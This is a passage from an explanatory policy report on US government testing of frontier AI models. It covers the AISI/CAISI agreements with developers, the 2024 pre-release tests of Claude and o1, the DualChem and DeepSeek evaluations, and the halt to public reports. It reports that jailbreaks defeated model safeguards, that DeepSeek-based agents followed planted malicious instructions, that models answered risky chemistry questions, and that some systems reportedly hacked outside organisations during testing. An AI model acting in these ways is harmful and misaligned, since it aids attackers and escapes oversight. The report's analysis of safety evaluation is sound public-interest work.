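Former officials who had worked on military AI saw less of a change. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had defended NSM-25's deadlines in 2024, found "more continuity than change" beyond the rhetoric. He noted that both presidents made the human chain of command responsible for the use of AI, and he thought an update to the autonomous weapons directive made sense. His main doubt was whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" either. But he warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen".

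Horowitz had helped to write the Biden-era policies, so he had some reason to see continuity. His comparison is also about military and intelligence uses of AI, where it holds up reasonably well. It does not extend to the tests of commercial models in Section 3.3, where most of the assigned tasks disappeared.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, disagreed with him even about the government's own use. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that NSPM-11 had no equivalent to the bans and precautions in Biden's framework. It also noted that Trump referred to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

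EPIC was right about the text of NSPM-11, but some safeguards could return through the policy due in September. Trump asked for that policy to be consistent with OMB's civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". According to GAO's list, those rules require agencies to assess the impact of high-impact AI before using it, monitor it for violations of privacy and civil rights, and give affected people a chance to appeal. How many of these requirements would apply to the intelligence agencies depended on how "appropriate" was interpreted.

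Other assessments depended on which earlier policy they used for comparison. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compared NSPM-11 with Biden's policy and described a "decisive shift" from governance first to speed first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) compared it with Trump's own 2025 policy and found new restraint in the surveillance ban and the testing requirements. Both can be right, since the administration could have become more careful than it was in 2025 and still asked for fewer safeguards than Biden had.

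Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, was unusual in discussing what had happened to the testing of frontier models. He wrote that Biden had routed it through NIST on a voluntary basis, whereas Trump "brings testing in-house" and makes assurance a term of the contract. He saw this as an advantage because the government can set conditions when it buys a product it could not build itself. He is right about the contracts, but "in-house" wrongly suggests that the same tests moved from NIST to the agencies. The agencies were already responsible for testing their own systems. Trump gave them common methods and more bargaining power over suppliers, but that power reaches only companies that want to sell to them. A model could also meet every requirement of a Pentagon contract and still give a member of the public dangerous help with a biological weapon.

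## Acting as the government's contact for AI companies

Section 3.3(c) of the memorandum (White House, 2024) made AISI the government's "primary" point of contact with private AI developers. The work began with an agreement, because a company is unlikely to hand over an unreleased product until both sides have settled who may use it, how the testers will protect it and what they may say about it. The company then had to provide access, through a private connection to its own servers or by delivering a copy. After the first two tests, AISI had to give the developer and the national security adviser its findings, along with any fixes worth making before release.

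Section 3.3(e)(iv) also required AISI to pass on to the developer any agency's warning of serious danger. This could include warnings about nuclear weapons, although the Energy Department led those assessments. If NNSA's testers found restricted data in a model's answers, an AISI employee without the right clearance might not know which answer had alarmed them, and so could not describe the fault the company had to fix. NNSA could avoid this problem by dealing with the company directly, as it was already doing with Anthropic, and the memorandum left room for this by calling AISI the "primary" contact.

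In its fact sheet, the White House said it chose AISI because the institute's technical experts understood a fast-changing technology and because the memorandum would make it easier for them to work with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

### The agreements of August 2024

AISI began acting as the government's contact for AI companies eight weeks before Biden formally assigned it that role, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. Such a document usually records what two parties intend without creating legally enforceable duties. NIST announced that AISI would get access to the companies' major new models before and after release, and would work with the companies on research into how to measure the models' abilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies,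 in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

NIST's announcement set no minimum period for testing before a release, did not define a "major" model, and did not commit the companies to act on AISI's suggestions. A company could have met the announced terms by sending AISI a finished model a few days before launch.

NIST said the agreements built on Biden's 2023 executive order and the companies' earlier voluntary commitments. The agreements outlasted the order because they were between the companies and AISI, and could continue if both sides wanted them to.

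AISI's budget was small for the job. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy put it at no more than $10 million, which had to cover guidance and benchmarks as well as dealings with companies. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put the unit's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart received. By then the unit had agreements with five developers.

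### What Commerce kept in June 2025

AISI changed a good deal at the start of Trump's term, and observers expected it to turn from AI safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Associated Press also mentions departures. NSM-25 remained in force throughout, so AISI was still the government's designated contact.

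On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He did not mention NSM-25, but he kept the contact role, in words so close to Section 3.3(c) that his staff probably worked from it.

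| | NSM-25, October 2024 | Commerce statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigned the job | The president | The Commerce Secretary, "under the direction of President Trump" |
| The role | "primary United States Government point of contact" with AI developers | industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" |
| Its purpose | Voluntary tests of frontier models for "safety, security, and trustworthiness" | Testing and joint research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" |
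| Risks to test for | Hacking, biological risks, chemical weapons, system autonomy and others, with civil rights and privacy where appropriate | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Adversaries' models | No specific task | Assess their abilities, their spread and any hidden "backdoors" |
| Serious warnings | AISI passes on any agency's findings to the developer | No mention |

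Autonomy and civil rights disappeared from the list of risks. The word "demonstrable" is harder to interpret. It might exclude dangers that nobody has yet seen in practice, which are often the ones that pre-release tests are meant to find. It might equally cover any risk that a test can show, and so exclude very little.

Lutnick's silence about warnings made no legal difference at first, because Section 3.3(e)(iv) applied to every agency for another year. He also could not order the Pentagon or the NSA to deal with companies through his department. After Trump rescinded the memorandum, Lutnick could still call CAISI the primary contact, but that designation did not bind other departments.

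Supporters of the Institute were relieved when it became CAISI in 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. That was a fair description of the unit's role as the contact for AI companies, because Lutnick told CAISI to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead the unclassified tests, much as Biden had.

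He also directed CAISI to represent the United States abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This fit awkwardly with its other tasks, because the same small staff would now look for dangers in a company's model and defend the company against foreign regulators. Companies might trust such a unit more and share more with it, but its testers might also become slower to report bad news.

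### What the AI Action Plan added

On 23 July 2025, the Trump White House published a broader AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan*. It recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with the developers. Other agencies would contribute expertise on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

That wording went further than Biden's, because it gave CAISI the lead on a list of risks that included nuclear risk, which NSM-25 had reserved for the Energy Department. But the plan consisted of "recommended policy actions", and NSM-25 was a presidential order still in force, so the Energy Department kept its formal lead on nuclear risk.

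The plan also made CAISI an adviser to much of the government. Homeland Security was to consult it when setting up a centre where operators of essential services could share information about threats to AI systems. ODNI was to consult it on a standard for checking the AI that intelligence agencies use, and agencies' security chiefs were to consult it when responding to AI failures.

Six months later the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, listed more tasks for CAISI. It was to help write technical standards for highly secure data centres and help collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects. CAISI and two research agencies were also to prioritise work on "AI control", which the committee's staff explained as keeping AI systems under human control. This made autonomy, a concern Lutnick had left out of CAISI's tests,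 a research topic.

None of these assignments came with funding. The plan called for recruiting leading AI researchers to CAISI and other agencies, but only Congress could fund the hiring. The committee's paper also mentioned a bill, passed by the committee in 2024, that would authorise a similar centre. Without such a law, a Commerce Secretary could rename the unit and rewrite its duties by announcement, as Lutnick had done.

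### Five companies under agreement

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the 2024 agreements, they covered tests before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing" under the updated terms.

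The announcement described the job in more detail than the 2024 announcement had. Developers frequently supplied versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies could take part and regularly gave feedback through TRAINS, the joint taskforce AISI had set up in 2024. The agreements also provided for testing in classified environments.

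NIST said the agreements would help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". It did not mention Britain's institute, which had featured prominently in 2024.

These terms let a company sign one agreement with Commerce and meet the government's specialists under it. Biden's staff had promised something similar in October 2024, when they spoke of "streamlined mechanisms" between AISI and the security agencies. Trump administration officials completed it 18 months later.

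The timing partly reflected a change of attitude in Washington. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and some form of clearance for new models. Axios called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. The change was smaller at CAISI, which had never stopped testing.

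### What a single contact saves, and the other doors

Section 3.3 gave testing or advisory roles to Commerce, Energy, the NSA and Homeland Security. If these four agencies had each negotiated separately with five developers, they would have needed 20 agreements, each with its own terms on secrecy and model transfer. With a single contact, they would have needed five, plus arrangements among themselves. A developer would also have fewer copies of an unreleased model to worry about, and agencies that wanted conflicting changes could settle the matter before contacting the company.

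The drawback of a single contact is that if it is short of staff, every agency's tests wait, and if other departments ignore it, the company hears only part of what the government knows. CAISI also had little to offer a company except expertise. Unlike a Pentagon contracting officer, it could not pay a company or end its contract.

Biden had left AI companies' other routes into the government open. Because agencies could run their own tests before buying, a company that wanted Pentagon contracts would still have had to satisfy a second set of testers. Trump made that route more important with the contract terms in NSPM-11, which an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, interpreted as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The security partnerships offered in the same memorandum and the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 also gave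 companies reasons to deal directly with the NSA.

The overlap annoyed some people inside the administration. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal account that some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. The company had practical reasons to prefer a unit whose staff and procedures it had known since 2024. A sceptic would add that CAISI was a comfortable contact because it could not block a release or cancel a contract.

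The Treasury also acted as a contact. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about safety problems at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. One source told Axios that companies and the operators of essential services trusted him as "a sober actor". Amazon raised its concerns around the time that Commerce issued its own order to Anthropic.

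Amazon broke no rule by going to Bessent. Section 3.3(e)(iv) set out how the government would pass a warning to a developer, but not how one company could report a problem with another's model. Still, an effective contact point would normally attract such reports even if no one had ordered it to take them. One case cannot show how companies usually behave, but this one suggests that a large company with an urgent worry wanted to reach someone close to the president.

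### Who ran the centre

CAISI lost two leaders in 2026, each within months. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mitchell (2026), writing in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, the department then picked someone else while Burns was still in the process of joining. A Commerce official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Axios reported that officials had pushed him out after four days, and the Associated Press described him as hired and then fired. The accounts differ over whether he had started the job, but all agree that he was out almost immediately.

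Burns had worked at the first two companies to sign agreements, so he would have known how developers prepare a model for release and whom to call at both. Companies he had not worked for might have worried about giving him their unreleased models. The department reversed its choice within days, when CAISI was about to announce agreements with three more developers.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall was in charge when CAISI announced the May agreements, but resigned after about three months. Officials confirmed his departure on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). He left without public explanation, according to Collins (2026), *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The head of NIST then became acting director while still running NIST.

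On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the technology news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

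The two sides explained the move differently. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around the time Fall replaced Burns. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, and said these showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. Both accounts may be true, but only the second implies that Commerce lost control because it had managed the job badly.

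The Associated Press followed on 8 November with the report that ABC News carried. Two former officials told its reporter, Garance Burke, that a White House office had recently become an informal supervisor of CAISSI's staff, at the administration's request. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The Information's sources were also unnamed, and neither story rests on a document that outsiders can check, but the two describe much the same change and draw on people in different positions.

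Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others thought being close to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

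The critics' concern needs some qualification, because Biden had never made AISI independent. It belonged to a department whose secretary answers to the president, and Biden had ordered it to send its findings to the national security adviser. White House staff would have seen the results anyway, but under the new arrangement they could also direct the people who produce them. If those people stop publishing, outsiders have little chance of noticing that a finding has changed between the test and the warning to the company. A permanent director and regular publication would help, but more money would not solve that problem.

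The White House did not answer the Associated Press's questions about CAISSI. It replied with a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI" (the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence).

The new force may become another contact for companies. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the force's job as coordinating federal AI policy and dealings with industry and public groups. In October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's work on AI.

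As of December 2026, CAISSI has the agreements with the five developers and the title that Lutnick gave its predecessor, so a company with a new model would still have good reason to call it first. But the official it reached might be reporting to Kratsios and Cairncross, and the company would probably also need to speak to the White House to get a decision on anything serious.

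## Testing models before release without classified information

Once a company had agreed to share an unreleased model, AISI had to find out what the model could do. For the two tests due by 22 April 2025, Section 3.3(e)(i) of the White House text lists the dangers to measure. AISI had to assess whether a model could:

- help someone carry out hacking operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
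- carry out malicious behaviour on its own
- automate the building and release of other models with such abilities.

AISI could add other risks. Its guidance for developers had to explain how to measure dangerous abilities, deal with social harms such as harassment and impersonation, prevent misuse, check that safeguards worked, and manage risk from before development through to release.

### The joint tests of late 2024

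AISI had already begun testing models before their release when Biden signed the memorandum. It had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024, two days before the signing. It then tested o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Britain's AI Safety Institute ran its own tests on both models, and the two institutes shared their findings with each developer before release.

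Both models are now outdated. Epoch AI's *o1* page ranks o1 first among the 86 models the group was tracking when OpenAI released it, and 124th among the 248 it tracked later. The tests are still the most detailed public record of how AISI evaluated models before release.

According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the testers had "a limited period" of access before release. NIST used the same phrase for o1 and gave no number of days for either model. According to the technical report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran the tests on a set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might have held the model back. They then adjusted their instructions and software, ran the full set, and wrote up the findings.

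The o1 test went less smoothly. The early version that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its answers, so staff added simple ways for it to recover from errors and reran all the tests. That version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Many of the tests ran the model as an agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, such as a command line. The model replied with a command, which the software ran on an isolated virtual computer. The software then added the output to the record of the exchange and sent the whole record back to the model for the next step. This continued until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

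AISI tested hacking ability with Cybench, a public collection of 40 puzzles from four professional competitions. In each puzzle the competitor has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI gave each model ten attempts at each puzzle, with a limit of 100 messages per attempt. It counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt worked, because a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has failed and try again. By this measure, o1 solved 18 of the 40 puzzles (45%), and the best of the other models solved 14 (35%). Averaged over all attempts, o1 succeeded about 35% of the time and the best of the others about 30%.

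The competitions also provided a rough human baseline, the time the fastest team needed for each puzzle. No model solved any of the 16 puzzles that took the fastest team longer than 75 minutes. o1 solved every puzzle that any other model solved, plus three more in cryptography.

The British institute used 47 hacking challenges. Outside and in-house experts wrote 32 of them privately, partly to keep the answers out of models' training data. Reviewers graded each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. The lowest grade was for a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and the next was for an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience.

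For biology, AISI tested Claude on 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research skills such as reading data tables and interpreting DNA sequences. Experts with doctorates had answered the same questions. Claude did worse than the experts in three of the five categories, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences when given specialist software. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish the results.

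The last set of tests was the most relevant to the memorandum's concern about models that build other models. AISI gave the model a machine-learning program to improve and scored the improvement from 0% (none) to 100% (the most that humans had achieved). The British tests covered software engineering and general reasoning.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
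|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The institutes also attacked Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards that AISI tested. The British testers, who also used private jailbreaks, could routinely get past the safeguards. The published o1 tests did not cover safeguards.

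Other agencies helped test o1, as Biden had intended. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits specialists from the NSA and CISA for help on hacking, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for help on biology. The hacking specialists read records of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the puzzles were. The agencies did this within eight weeks of Biden signing the memorandum, apparently without needing classified tests.

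### How far to trust the scores

Both technical reports begin with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The scores probably understate what the models could do, because the testers had little time, spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and expected the public to find better ways of using the models after release.

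The scores were also imprecise. The standard error on o1's Cybench result was eight percentage points, almost as large as its lead over the other models. Between the two reports, the share of Cybench puzzles Claude solved rose from 32.5% to 35%, and its score on apprentice-level hacking rose from 36% to 46% while the number of tasks at that level fell from 14 to 13. The o1 report gives two scores for o1 at that level, 46% in the opening summary and 36% in the detailed results. NIST published the lower figure.

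Comparing a new model with those already on sale was a sensible shortcut for testers who had to work fast. If the new model is no better at hacking than one anybody can already use, releasing it probably adds little danger. But the method works less well over a series of releases, because each model might be only slightly better than the last and cause no alarm, while the total increase in hacking ability over two years is very large. A fixed threshold would catch this, but neither institute announced one.

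AISI's biology tests measured only whether a model could help with ordinary laboratory research and did not cover weapons. The testers acknowledged this limit and wrote that a better test would have people carry out real laboratory tasks with a model's help. Such "uplift" studies measure how much a model adds to what a person could do alone.

AISI tested two frontier models before release, the number Biden's order called for, and had published both sets of results by 18 December 2024, 33 days before Trump took office. On a strict reading only o1 counts, because the testing of Claude ended before Biden signed the order. This matters little, since the order required AISI only to "pursue" tests and an official could reasonably have counted both.

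The two tests did not cover all the dangers the order listed. The published results include nothing on chemical weapons. The hacking tasks gave some evidence of what a model could do on its own, but the British institute could not draw strong conclusions about planning and carrying out long attacks. The public learned the results 28 days after Claude went on sale and 13 days after o1 did.

### Guidance and benchmarks

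AISI published a first draft of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration. It took comments until 15 March, about five weeks before the deadline, and does not seem to have published a final version in time. Developers could still use the drafts, but a draft gives a company little to cite when a customer or regulator asks whether it has followed the government's advice.

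On 24 November 2026, CAISSI asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. The draft overlaps with the guidance Biden had requested on measuring abilities relevant to weapons and hacking. It came 19 months after his deadline and more than five months after Trump cancelled the order.

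Something similar happened with the benchmarks that Biden had ordered. In October and November 2024, AISI and the British and Singaporean institutes ran a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released, using three public benchmarks, including one that covered 14 languages. According to the trial's account on NIST's website, at least two of the three were probably "saturated", meaning that good models already scored close to the maximum. The institutes wanted to practise testing together and did not expect new findings.

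In October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale developed it with the unit under an agreement announced in February 2025, and the government chose the subject. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions. Specialists wrote them, and reviewers with doctorates checked them.

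Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised a possible danger. Contrary to researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

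DualChem begins to fill the gap in chemistry that the 2024 tests left. But it measures a model's answers to questions, which does not show that a novice could make anything with them. Scale also has a commercial interest in the approach. Its policy head told FedScoop that the company could easily build such tests "over and over again" in other fields.

### From American models to Chinese ones

After Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CAISI in June 2025 to assess adversaries' AI, its best-known public evaluations were of Chinese models that were already available. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. According to CAISI's summary, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's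 most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

These figures support warning businesses not to rely on DeepSeek's built-in safeguards, but they are weaker evidence that American safeguards were sound. A year earlier, AISI had found that public jailbreaks defeated Claude's safeguards in most cases, so the 8% depends partly on which jailbreak the testers chose and which models they compared.

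CAISI published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026, four days before it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Unlike the 2024 tests, these studies did not require the developer's permission or have to be finished before release, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. CAISI also did not risk losing access if the results embarrassed the company.

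CAISI moved its published work towards foreign models but kept testing American ones with much less publicity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several versions of the company's defence against jailbreaks before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen the defence. The company had an interest in presenting the collaboration favourably, but little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

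The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) says CAISI had "published more than 40 model evaluations", but NIST's May announcement counted evaluations *completed*, including some of unreleased models that CAISI could hardly have reported on publicly. The figure is best read as NIST's own count of its testing, most of which outsiders have never seen. The public record that other writers cite is far shorter and consists mainly of the two joint tests of 2024 and the DeepSeek reports.

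### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's summary of the story named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. The White House and CAISI did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions, and a White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

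The Journal's unnamed sources linked the decision to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had at first given only to selected organisations so they could look for security flaws. Anthropic released a public version with extra safeguards the same week.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A government report that ranks models by hacking skill could tell criminals which one to use, and a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could show them how to do the same. Published test questions also lose their value, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. Scale kept the DualChem questions private for this reason.

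But a pause on all public reports goes further than these arguments require. To reduce the risk that models will learn the questions, a testing body can hide them and still publish scores, as the British institute did with its 32 private hacking challenges. It can also withhold results on one sensitive subject, as the same institute did with biology. Secrecy helps least for models whose weights are already public, since an attacker can download and test them himself, while a hospital or small business may depend on someone else's results.

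In a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, called for CAISI to resume publishing its research on frontier models (Budd, 2026). His office released the letter four days later (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). To make his case, Budd praised CAISI for exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models and so helping American businesses avoid them. He also argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's staff had become a trusted resource for American AI companies.

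Budd did not oppose the new order. He praised the NSA's expertise, agreed that the government had to protect essential services, and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which left room for withholding dangerous details. The letter matters mainly because it came from a senator of the president's party who supported the classified tests. But his strongest argument was about foreign models, and he said less about whether the public should see results for an American company's unreleased product.

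Researchers and policy groups made broader objections. Jake Taylor, who set up the centre at NIST and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wanted Washington to check powerful systems consistently against safety benchmarks "that are public and interpretable". *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, August 2026) cited reports from that summer that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked outside organisations during testing. Biden's list of dangers included AI that could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", which covers such incidents, but the 2024 tests had examined that danger only in part.

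The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) a week after the Journal's story. It argued that the administration had damaged trust in its ability to oversee AI by gutting agencies, sending contradictory signals on regulation, and being open to outside interests. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith". These critics were asking for more than the return of CAISI's reports. Outsiders can check the score in a report only if they also have the questions, the method or the model.

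### Testing since the halt

Public information about the government's tests became scarcer over the summer. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents despite the agreement. Outsiders could therefore read neither the results nor the rules for the tests.

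NIST continued some public work on AI testing. On 27 July it opened AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that NIST does not share elsewhere (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Together with DualChem in October and the uplift draft in November, the platform suggests that the administration was willing to publish methods, general scores and advice. But CAISI did not resume publishing its own assessments of named models, and on 8 November ABC News still described the unit as having stopped publishing its research. The public therefore got more recent results on frontier models from Scale's announcement of DualChem than from CAISI, which had helped to create the test.

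The partnership with Britain, which had shaped the 2024 tests, also came under strain. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the British institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that the decision concerned British officials. Two years earlier, Anthropic had given both institutes early access to a much weaker model. The case shows that a voluntary arrangement offers little protection, because a company can withdraw when its most capable model, the one testers most want to see, is ready.

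## Classified tests for nuclear, chemical and biological risks

Biden gave nuclear tests to the Energy Department, whose cleared staff can check a model's answers on weapons design against restricted data. The Atomic Energy Act makes information on weapons design secret because of its subject, no matter who produces it, a principle that lawyers call "born secret". A physicist could therefore create restricted data by working out a design detail from published science, and so, in principle, could an AI model. That is probably why Biden excluded nuclear risk from AISI's work even when a test used no secrets. An unclassified question might produce a secret answer, which an AISI employee without the right clearance would then read.

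In section 3.3(i) of the memorandum, Biden also told the Energy and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies to consider AI when deciding what to declassify, because AI systems had shown they could recover hidden information from redacted data.

### The procedure Biden ordered

Section 3.3(f)(iii) required the Energy Department to work mainly through NNSA, and closely with AISI and the NSA. The department had to try to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, where NNSA would run automated evaluations and human red-teaming. NNSA staff had to update the evaluations regularly, and the department had to build an interface for the red-teaming.

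Biden also asked for "technical and legal tooling" to move models to the testers quickly and securely, whether they were the government's own, open-weight or proprietary. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a proprietary model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, so a company would want to know who could copy them and what would happen to the copy. NNSA was concerned that classified information might leave with the model.

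The department had 30 days to complete an initial evaluation of the model's nuclear and radiological knowledge, starting when NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level". Time spent on contracts or on the transfer did not count.

NNSA had to test each model without significant changes and, where appropriate, again after fine-tuning, which is extra training on specialised examples. The unmodified model is close to what a customer would use, but the fine-tuned one better shows what a foreign weapons programme could do if it stole the weights and trained the model further on its own data. A model fine-tuned on restricted data may be able to repeat it, so the testers would have to keep that copy inside the facility or destroy it.

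Once a year the Department of Energy had to send the president an assessment with a short summary of every evaluation from the previous 12 months and a recommendation on whether anything needed correcting. It also had to state whether its scientific tools and methods were good enough. That last requirement was sensible, because a model's poor score means little if the test was weak, but it left the department to judge its own work.

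### The nuclear classifier

NNSA had begun red-teaming Claude six months before Biden signed the memorandum, so it already had a way to test at least one company's models in a secure environment. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a digest of a WIRED article, the Energy Department already had top secret servers from Amazon's cloud business, where NNSA tested successive versions of Claude. Because they used a commercial cloud service, NNSA and Anthropic did not have to build a new facility first.

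After about a year of this testing, NNSA and Anthropic began developing a safeguard, which the company announced in August 2025. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes it as a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that a company might want help with this because it can be hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb.

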